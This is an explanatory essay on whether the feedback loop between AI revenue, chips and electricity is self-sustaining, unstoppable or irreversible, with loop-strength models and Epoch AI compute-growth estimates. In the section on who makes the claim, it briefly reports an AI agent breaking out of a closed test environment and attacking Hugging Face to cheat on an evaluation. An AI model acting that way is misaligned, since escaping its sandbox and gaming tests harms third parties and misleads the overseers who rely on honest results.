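# Feedback loops between AI, computing power and energy: are they self-reinforcing and irreversible?

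## What the claim says

The AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT need a great deal of computing power, which requires chips, buildings and electricity. Revenue from selling AI pays for some of this. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and power plants, which are then used to make AI better still. This is a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes in which an increase in one thing leads to a further increase in the same thing.

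Several people who run AI companies say the feedback loop is already operating. A stronger version of the claim is that the loop now reinforces itself, that nobody can stop it, and that its effects are permanent. These are three separate assertions, although people often make them together.

### From chip design to power station

Compute is the usual term for the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training produces a model, the core program of an AI system, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust these numbers to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. Running the finished model, called inference, means using the numbers to calculate an answer to a user's request. One answer takes far less calculation than a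 training run, but each request requires a new calculation.

Most of this calculation happens on AI chips, processors built for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them, most often the Taiwanese company TSMC. In a chip factory, or fab, machines print circuits onto silicon discs layer by layer. The finest layers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the Dutch company ASML builds. A new fab takes years to build and equip.

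AI processors handle so much data that they need very fast memory right beside them. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron provide this by stacking memory chips. Another plant then mounts the stacks and the processor on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the others. For example, a fab with spare capacity cannot increase the supply of AI chips without memory to go with them.

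The packaged chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres, where operators wire thousands of chips together and install cooling equipment. A few companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's large data centres. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from such companies. The owners' spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets is called capital spending, or capex.

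The chain ends with electricity. The largest data centres now need so much that their owners describe them in gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Supplying these data centres requires generating that power and building the lines and transformers that bring it to the site.

The most explicit account of the loop is *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Suppose a company's compute doubles. It can then run twice as many copies of its model, and if there is paying work for every copy, revenue nearly doubles. It can also use twice as much compute for training, so the next model is better and customers will pay more for it. The company spends the extra revenue on more chips, and the loop repeats. To show how strong the loop could become,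 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human office worker. The chip might bring in $20 an hour, or even $200, and at those margins investment in chips would rise from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions.

The argument depends heavily on that imagined chip, and assumes a "digital worker" that can complete open-ended jobs by itself. It leaves aside whether or when such a worker will arrive. 80,000 Hours also describes how the loop could wind down. More compute might stop producing better models, or revenue might be too low. And if AI has no robots to act for it, people may eventually have all the AI thinking they can use, and another chip would then earn less than it costs. Something similar happened with electric light, which changed the world, but people did not keep buying more and more of it once their homes had it.

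Theorists have given more attention to a different loop, in which AI improves its own software. This loop could in principle run for a while on existing chips, and those who consider it more important picture an explosive phase of three to 12 months. The hardware loop is slower because it depends on factories, and people who put most weight on it tend to expect an acceleration spread over five to 20 years.

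### Who makes the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put intelligence and energy together in October 2023, in a long statement of faith in technology and markets. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "we should place intelligence and energy in a positive feedback loop" and push both without limit. ("Positive" here means reinforcing. It is not a term of praise, though Andreessen plainly approves.)

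The sentence describes a goal. Andreessen wrote that intelligence *is* in an upward spiral, as more people join the market economy, as they work more closely with machines, and as AI contributes. He wrote only that energy *should* be in one. His own example suggests why he chose the weaker word. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000. The United States never built them, and Andreessen blames bad ideas that in effect outlawed nuclear fission. If he is right about the cause, politics held back an energy build-out for half a century, which counts against the view that nothing can hold back the current one.

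Other passages are closer to prediction. Andreessen borrows the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, and says it "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". But he also calls for deliberate effort to keep the spiral going, and warns that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which assumes that AI can be slowed down.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came nearer to describing the loop as a fact. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, began with software. AI tools were already helping researchers to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He then turned to "other self-reinforcing loops", and the one about hardware is a single sentence: "The economic value creation has started a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout". In business talk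 a flywheel is a process in which each success makes the next one easier. (In engineering it is a heavy wheel that stores the energy somebody puts into it and, left alone, slows down.)

Altman's essay describes the flywheel as already under way, then forecasts what comes next. Robots that build other robots, and "in some sense, datacenters that can build other datacenters", were by his account not far off. In his scenario, people would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then run the whole supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving the trucks and staffing the factories, and so build more robots, chip factories and data centres. As the making of data centres becomes automatic, he expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, which would leave energy as the main expense. A single request uses little energy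 even now. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, what an oven uses in a little over a second.

The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) traces the term to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 defined the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. In July 2026 Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The quoted remark does not mention chips or power. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports it alongside an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

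Other industry leaders make similar claims. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Elon Musk has been making the argument since January 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case to economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, called it "evident" that the singularity is in its early stages. But he spent most of the lecture on how humanity could share the benefits if it exercised "proper foresight and restraint", which suggests he thinks people can still influence the outcome.

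Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2026, gave the idea its most physical form. They read Altman as saying that people, capital, chips, electricity and robots reinforce one another until the change is irreversible. This is a fair account of the middle section of Altman's essay, except for "irreversible", a word the essay does not contain. The closest he came was his opening line, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so the metaphor does suggest irreversibility. But later in the essay Altman wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", that society has to decide on the broad bounds within which people use AI, and that we should solve the problem of making AI do what people want before spreading superintelligence widely. He seems to think that much is still undecided.

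Riemer and Peter, who think Altman is wrong about the singularity, reply that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the one that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. To improve a model, somebody has to start another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that models help with parts of this, such as writing code or generating training data, but always within a process that people started. Axios similarly says that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

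This objection works better against Vinge's singularity than against Altman's flywheel. The hardware loop depends on companies that keep ordering chips because the last order paid off, not on a model that rewrites its own weights. A loop that passes through human decisions can still reinforce itself. In a bank run, every withdrawal is somebody's free choice, and each one makes the next more likely. The objection has more force on the question of whether the loop can be stopped. If people start every training run and sign every chip order, they could in principle decline to, whatever the pressure to carry on.

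Other critics focus on the people making the claim. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) dismisses many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought about the future. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a narrative pushed by technology's "prophets", who also promote the idea that only they can keep people safe from it. Altman and Andreessen do have a financial stake in the answer, though that does not make them wrong. Investors who believe in the feedback loop also help drive it by supplying some of the money.

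### Six premises

In its full-strength form, the claim needs all of the following:

1. Better AI brings in more money.
2. The money becomes more chips and power.
3. More chips and power make better AI.
4. The circle is strong enough to sustain itself.
5. Nothing physical, financial or political can halt it.
6. What it has built cannot be undone.

Premises 1 to 3 form the loop, and each could fail on its own. Competition could push prices down so far that better models earn their developers no more than the old ones did. If the chip industry cannot expand quickly, more investment could raise the price of chips instead of their number. Or models could stop improving no matter how much compute developers add.

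Premise 4 requires more than three working links. An extra dollar of revenue might lead to more chips, better AI and then another 50 cents of revenue, which leads to another 25 cents. All three links work in this example, but the effect still fades unless money keeps coming from elsewhere.

Altman asserts premises 1 and 2 outright in his flywheel sentence, and his word "compounding" suggests premise 4. Wong and Warzel add premise 6 with the word "irreversible". Andreessen's description of a machine that never ends comes closest to premise 5, and it appears alongside his plea not to slow AI down.

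Premises 4, 5 and 6 do not come as a package. Any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

The first premise to consider is premise 4. A process can be self-reinforcing and still be reversible. An epidemic sustains itself as long as each patient infects more than one other person, yet quarantine can end it, and life may then go back to what it was. Similarly, revenue from AI could fund further building until governments refused permits and power, after which the owners could scrap the chips and sell the land.

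A case where only premise 5 holds is harder to picture, but a race between rival states would come close. Each government would use taxes to fund data centres at a loss, and none would dare to stop before the others. The loop would not sustain itself, because outside money would drive it. If the rivalry faded, the chips would wear out and might leave little behind.

Premise 6 could hold alone if investors lost patience and the building stopped. The loop would have been too weak to sustain itself, and a lack of finance would have halted it. But the power stations would still be standing, and engineers would still know how to train the models. Similarly, when the money ran out in the railway manias of the nineteenth century, much of the track stayed.

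## When a feedback loop sustains itself

Premise 4 is that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Testing this requires more precise terms than are usual in the debate. People use "feedback loop", "exponential growth", "acceleration" and "explosion" almost interchangeably, although an ordinary savings account only ever has the first two.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In an essay on where to intervene in complex systems, the systems analyst Donella Meadows distinguished reinforcing loops, in which an increase leads to further increases, from balancing loops, in which an increase sets off something that reduces it. Flu spreads through a reinforcing loop because each newly infected person can infect others. A thermostat creates a balancing loop by turning the heating off when a room gets too warm.

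*Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects*, part of a Penn State course, classifies feedback loops by the signs of their links. A link is positive if the two quantities it connects move in the same direction, and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of negative links is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing. More AI revenue leads to more chip orders, and more chips lead to more revenue, so that loop is reinforcing. But more orders also raise chip prices, and higher prices discourage orders, so that loop has one negative link and is balancing. Both loops affect orders at the same time, and the signs alone do not show which has the larger effect.

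Reinforcing loops amplify falls as well as rises. In one of Penn State's examples, falling investment reduces profits, which reduces investment further. The loop between AI revenue and chips could run downwards in the same way.

Meadows thought a balancing loop usually takes effect sooner or later. An epidemic, for example, eventually runs out of people to infect. But the balancing loop may act late. A power plant takes several years to build and then lasts about 30, so almost every electricity industry swings between too much capacity and too little.

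### From a loop to an explosion

Nearly every technology has a feedback loop. For example, better chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Finding a loop in AI therefore proves little, because the existence of a loop does not by itself determine how growth will proceed (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

One possible growth law is steady exponential growth, as in a savings account. At 6% interest, $100 earns $6 in the first year, and by the time the balance reaches $1,000 it earns $60 a year. The growth rate stays at 6% and the balance doubles about every 12 years, although growth looks faster and faster on a chart because the dollar amounts keep rising.

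In self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate rises as the system grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI as the case where AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour. This condition matters because many things will speed up if somebody keeps adding people and money.

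Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research non-profit, uses a small example to show when growth stays steady and when it speeds up. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of that output back in, so its inputs grow by two units, or 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, 1% growth takes four units. If output has also doubled, to 40, a tenth of it is enough to keep growth at 1%. If output has quadrupled, to 80, inputs grow by 2%. If inputs then double again and output quadruples again, growth rises to 4%.

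Human population accelerated like this for most of recorded history. According to Forethought, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

If growth accelerates steeply enough, the formula that describes it reaches infinity on a definite date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted such a formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The growth rate had risen almost exactly in proportion to the population, perhaps because people who can communicate are better at overcoming nature together. The fitted formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, and it typically differs from the estimates by only about 7%.

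That day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. When the paper came out, Time magazine noted that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Using data up to 2023, the physicist Victor Yakovenko finds that the same kind of curve describes growth since about 1700, but now reaches infinity in 2030. So a formula can fit past data very well and still be useless as a forecast.

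The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that common models of AI progress conflate accelerating growth with growth that reaches infinity. Their equations treat feedback as continuous, as if a trip round the loop took no time, and in their usual form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. In real loops, each trip takes time. If that time has a minimum, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Growth could reach infinity only if the trips got shorter so quickly that infinitely many fitted into a finite period.

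The hardware loop is unlikely to produce growth that reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord gives designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet chipmaking as an example of a loop that takes decades. Growth from the hardware loop could still accelerate. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would be startling, but it would not reach infinity by any date if the pattern continued.

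### Measuring the strength of a loop

Economists use elasticities to work out which kind of growth a loop produces. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more compute makes AI 0.5% better, the elasticity of AI quality with respect to compute is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues draw a loop as a chain of such links and multiply the elasticities along it. In a hypothetical example, 1% more compute makes AI 0.5% better, 1% better AI brings in 1.2% more revenue, and 1% more revenue buys 1% more new compute each year. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6, so a 1% larger stock of compute leads to 0.6% larger purchases. A weak link lowers the whole product, and a link with an elasticity of zero breaks the loop.

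When several loops feed the same stock, their strengths add up. Suppose better AI also helps engineers design chips, and this second loop has a strength of 0.3. The total is then 0.9. A third loop with a strength of 0.2 would bring it to 1.1.

The step from 0.9 to 1.1 makes all the difference, because a growth rate is a ratio: what a system adds in a year, divided by what it already has. In symbols, if A is the stock and Ȧ the amount added per year, the growth rate is Ȧ/A, and the total strength of the loops is the elasticity of Ȧ to A. This gives three regimes:

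- **Below 1**, a stock that is 1% larger adds less than 1% more, so the growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out".
- **At exactly 1**, the stock and the additions rise in step, and growth is exponential.
- **Above 1**, the additions outpace the stock, the growth rate rises, and the system has self-sustaining acceleration.

Growth can continue even when a feedback loop fizzles out. With a total strength of 0.5, a stock that never wears out keeps growing forever, roughly with the square of the elapsed time, but its percentage growth rate dwindles. By contrast, the 1960 population formula had a total strength of about 2.

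Multiplying also avoids the problem that nobody agrees on how to measure the quality of an AI system. The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In the money loop, the choice of scale doesn't affect the result because AI quality is only a middle link. On a scale that doubles every percentage improvement, 1% more compute produces twice the percentage gain in quality, but each 1% gain in quality brings in half as much extra revenue, so the product stays the same.

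Simple addition works only when a single stock builds up. AI has several, including chips, data and better software, and each can feed the others. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues use a method developed in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The method puts all the elasticities into a table, or matrix, and reduces them to one number, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which again has a threshold of 1.

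The fuller model includes the money loop, which runs through economic output. If this loop is strong enough, it can produce acceleration even if AI does no research. But the calculation assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more new compute, which is premise 2 in numerical form. If some of the money only raises chip prices, 1% more output leads to less than 1% more new compute, and the loop weakens.

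### Why the total changes

A total above 1 today may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others, and that progress will therefore come in "growth spurts".

If a job has two stages that take 50 hours each and AI makes the second ten times faster, the job shrinks from 100 hours to 55. Making that stage ten times faster again saves only another four and a half hours, and no improvement to it can bring the job below 50 hours because the first stage has become a bottleneck. Chipmaking could face the same limit if AI designed a chip in an afternoon but builders still needed years to build the factory.

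Other improvements have a limit. If software already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, engineers can double its efficiency only once.

Elasticities can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a total below 1 today does not settle the matter either. (Their own rough estimate for the software loop is below the threshold and rising.)

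Forethought describes accelerating growth as always part of an S-curve, which steepens at first and flattens as the system nears some limit. This is a reasonable expectation for anything physical, but it isn't very reassuring because, as Ord points out, the limit may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. In that case, a great deal can happen before growth slows.

### A worked example

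Suppose a company owns a stock of compute, K, measured in some convenient unit. Each year the stock earns 0.8 × K^a. The company reinvests half of this, and a new unit costs 1, so it buys 0.4 × K^a units. Meanwhile a fifth of the stock wears out. The growth rate is therefore:

(0.4 × K^a − 0.2 × K) ÷ K

The exponent a is the elasticity of earnings with respect to compute. Nothing else in this loop varies, so a is also the strength of the loop. The table shows what happens to a company that starts with one unit and reinvests once a year.

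| a | Growth at K = 1 | Growth at K = 10 | Stock after 10 years | Stock after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | about 5% | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6.2 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 20% | about 43% | 12.9 | about 7,000 |

When a = 1, the company buys 0.4 units a year for every unit it owns and loses 0.2, so it grows by 20% a year indefinitely.

With a = 0.8, each extra unit earns less than the one before. At K = 10 the company buys about 2.5 units and loses 2 to wear, so it grows. At K = 32 it earns 12.8, buys 6.4 units and loses 6.4, so growth stops. Wear is a balancing loop, and at this size it cancels out the reinforcing loop.

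With a = 1.2, the growth rate is about 43% at K = 10 and 80% at K = 100, and keeps rising. If the company could reinvest continuously and new compute appeared at once, the formula would give infinite compute after a little over 17 years. Because the company reinvests only once a year, it has about 500 units after 17 years, which illustrates Ord's point about the length of the loop.

After three years, the three companies own 1.67, 1.73 and 1.80 units, differences that noisy data would easily hide. So a few years of fast growth are weak evidence about which regime a system is in.

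The elasticity also doesn't show whether a loop replaces what it uses up. If the company with a = 1 earned 0.3 × K instead of 0.8 × K, its stock would shrink by 5% a year, even though the strength of its loop would still be 1. With a = 1.2, a company that starts with less than 1/32 of a unit can't reinvest fast enough to replace what wears out, and its stock dwindles to nothing. Replacement therefore needs a separate test, because the elasticity rule tests only whether a loop's growth rate rises with size. Premise 4, read plainly, requires only that the loop replace what it uses up, while a claim about a singularity also requires that its growth rate rise with size.

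### Money from outside

Suppose that investors back the company with a = 0.8 and supply whatever money it needs to keep growing at 20% a year. At K = 1 they add nothing. At K = 10 they pay for about 1.5 of the 4 units it buys each year, at K = 32 for half of its purchases, and at K = 100 for 24 of the 40 units.

Compute grows by a steady 20% a year, just as it does in the company with a = 1, so compute growth alone doesn't distinguish the two. Revenue also rises, by about 16% a year, because more compute earns more money. But revenue per unit of compute has fallen from 0.8 to 0.32 by the time K reaches 100. If the investors leave at that point, the stock of compute shrinks back towards 32, at first by about 4% a year.

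A company that depends on outside money may still become self-sustaining. The company with a = 1.2 would fail if it started too small, but once investors had funded its growth past 1/32 of a unit, it could grow without them. People who invest in young technology companies are often betting on something like this. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment finances most of what AI developers spend, but we can't tell from that fact alone whether the developers could eventually grow without it.

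Whether investors are outside the loop is also debatable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another version of their model in which better AI brings developers a bigger budget, from customers or investors. This is closer to how developers get their money. But investors expect later revenue to repay them, and they will probably stop investing if it does not come.

### A nuclear reactor and Moore's law

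Nuclear engineers have exact names for these situations. As World Nuclear News' *First for accelerator-driven nuclear reactor* explains, a reactor is critical when each fission, the splitting of an atom, leads on average to one more. It is supercritical when the number of fissions is rising, and subcritical when the number is falling and the reaction will die out. The threshold of 1 here is the one in the replacement test and is unrelated to the elasticity threshold, which is also 1. In a slightly supercritical reactor, the number of fissions grows exponentially, at a steady rate.

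A nuclear reactor running at constant power is exactly critical, which means its reinforcing loop, the chain reaction, sustains itself without growing. Operators raise the power by pulling the control rods, which absorb neutrons, partly out of the core, and stop the chain reaction by pushing them all the way in. They can do this because the designers built in the rods beforehand and because a small share of the neutrons appears with a delay, which slows the loop enough to give operators time to act.

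MYRRHA, a Belgian reactor project, closely resembles the company with the generous investors. The reactor is subcritical by design. A particle accelerator keeps the reaction going, and turning off the beam halts it immediately. Such a reactor can produce a lot of power while the beam is on. If each neutron leads to 0.95 more, every neutron from outside results in 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 neutrons, counting itself.

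Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades because the industry kept putting in more and more labour and capital. It seems to be the best precedent for a self-sustaining hardware loop, since better chips help engineers design their successors. But Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by economists, put the elasticity in semiconductors well below 1, which means that progress would have slowed with a fixed number of researchers.

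Some of that money came from selling chips, so if the loop is defined broadly enough to include those sales, part of the growth came from within it. The extra engineers still had to come from the rest of the economy. Steady exponential growth may even be a sign that a loop relies on outside inputs. A loop can produce such growth on its own only if its strength is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence, while a weaker loop can produce it for as long as its outside inputs keep growing.

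AI might supply the missing labour. Ord describes a 1985 thought experiment in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical. It leaves out the growing need for capital, the physical limits of chips, and the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips, however fast the researchers design it.

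## How fast compute is growing

If the loop were speeding up by itself, compute would be growing at a rising rate. The growth rate is hard to measure because chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. It estimates chip sales from company accounts and tracks individual data centres using satellite images and permits.

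### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their chips differ greatly in speed, so the database counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of one, and its newer B300 as about 2.5. These ratios come from the peak speeds on specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

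Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates Nvidia's chip sales. The group takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it between chip types using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated average price. The results can be compared with figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. This comparison isn't fully independent, because the group raised its assumed prices slightly when a corrected version of the model overshot Huang's Hopper figure.

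Estimates for other companies are less certain. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI relies on statements from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from the factories. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records some large corrections. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the compute in TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Most of its 90% uncertainty ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it.

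Growth rates are more reliable than totals because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out. Errors that change over time still distort growth rates. The TPU correction was partly for such an error, since it assumed that Google had switched to newer chips sooner.

### Measuring data centres

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes how the group identifies this equipment in satellite images and combines that evidence with permits and company statements. Where the number and type of chips are known, the group calculates the power from those instead, which is more reliable. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To estimate compute,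 it usually multiplies the power by the efficiency of the chips the owner is most likely to use.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and 44% by September. Part of that increase came from a wider search, so the database's total is a poor measure of how fast compute is growing. The database is better for tracking the largest site, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest data centres first, though it may have missed one outside the United States.

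### What the growth figures measure

The table gives the main growth rates. "3.3 times a year" means a quantity ends the year 3.3 times as large as it began.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Compute sold each quarter | 2023 only | about 6 times | under 5 months |
| Compute sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 times | 9 months |
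| Compute at the largest site | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power at the largest site | since mid-2024 | about 2.3 times | 10 months |

The first row comes from an estimate that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 times. Epoch fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter, which is what the chip industry adds to the installed stock, though the estimate's headline refers to the "total available computing capacity" of AI chips, which sounds like the stock itself.

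The next two rows come from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026), which estimates the same quantity again. The January figure is an average over a period that includes the exceptional year of 2023, while the October figure leaves that year out, so growth did not fall from 3.3 to 2.5 times during 2026. In the January data, chip sales rose from about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

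If sales grow by the same multiple every year, the stock eventually grows by that multiple too. But after a surge in sales, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while, as it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled that year to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while the compute added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

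We can roughly estimate earlier years from these rounded figures. If the stock tripled to 20 million, it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and companies added about 13.3 million in 2025. In 2024 they would have added about 4.9 million to a stock of 1.7 million. So the stock grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier.

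Not all of these chips are running, because data centres take time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

Epoch AI also does not subtract worn-out or retired chips. This makes little difference at the current rate of growth. If a fifth of the stock had worn out in 2025, as in the example of the company that reinvests its earnings, the loss would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what companies added. Wear would matter much more if purchases stopped growing.

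### The largest site

In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten such observations and found that the computing power of the largest known site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. With so few data points, the result is sensitive to errors. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and opening dates within their likely margins of error, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

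Colossus 2, also in Memphis, holds the current record. Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. Extending the June trend line to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, so the record has grown almost exactly in line with a steady exponential.

This trend may be a poor guide to the world total, because an owner can build a larger site by concentrating chips that would otherwise have gone to several smaller ones. The record is more relevant to how large a training run one site could support, though owners often divide a site between many tasks.

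### More chips or better chips

Compute can grow because companies buy more chips or because each chip is faster. In 2023 it grew for both reasons. According to Epoch AI's January data, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as in the same quarter of 2022. The average chip was also about 2.2 times as fast, because the H100 had largely replaced the A100. Together, these increases raised the total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold almost sixfold.

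More recent growth has relied more on the number of chips. Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total compute shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20% faster. The third-quarter shipments came to about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips the database counts for 2022 and 2023 combined.

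The record sites show a similar split. Power at the largest site grew about 2.3 times a year and compute 3.3 times, so compute per watt improved by roughly 40% a year. For the whole industry, Epoch AI combines growth of about 70% a year in hyperscalers' capital spending with growth of about 30% a year in the compute that chips provide per dollar. Together, these imply that compute grows about 2.2 times a year, a little below the measured rate.

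If chip buyers stopped increasing their spending, the amount of compute sold each year would still grow as chips improved, but by about 30% instead of 150%. The current pace of growth therefore depends mainly on more money, factory output and electricity.

### Why inference capacity grows faster

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents understates some of the progress in hardware. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

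The main reason is that peak speed often doesn't limit inference. A model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and the processor may spend much of its time waiting for them. Faster memory shortens the wait. More memory lets the chip serve more users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Large models also run on many chips, which need fast links to exchange results.

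Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, but it counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak speed is about the same. The index that Li used, described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, takes memory and the links between chips into account. Memory is particularly important for agents, which often have to store a long record of their work.

Inference capacity also depends heavily on the task. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The range mostly reflects differences in how much text each request contained. Epoch AI also found that inference capacity was more than tripling each year.

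AI developers sell inference, so this growth means that the hardware can supply considerably more paid work than the figures for raw compute suggest. But we cannot tell from a single year's growth of 4.6 times whether the rate is rising, and some of the gain may have come from a one-off change of chip generation.

### Is growth accelerating?

Self-sustaining acceleration would raise the growth rate of compute, but that rate has fallen since 2023. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The growth rate of the stock fell from roughly 290% in 2024 to 200% in 2025. These percentages depend on rounded estimates, but the decline does not, because the stock grew faster in 2025 than the additions to it.

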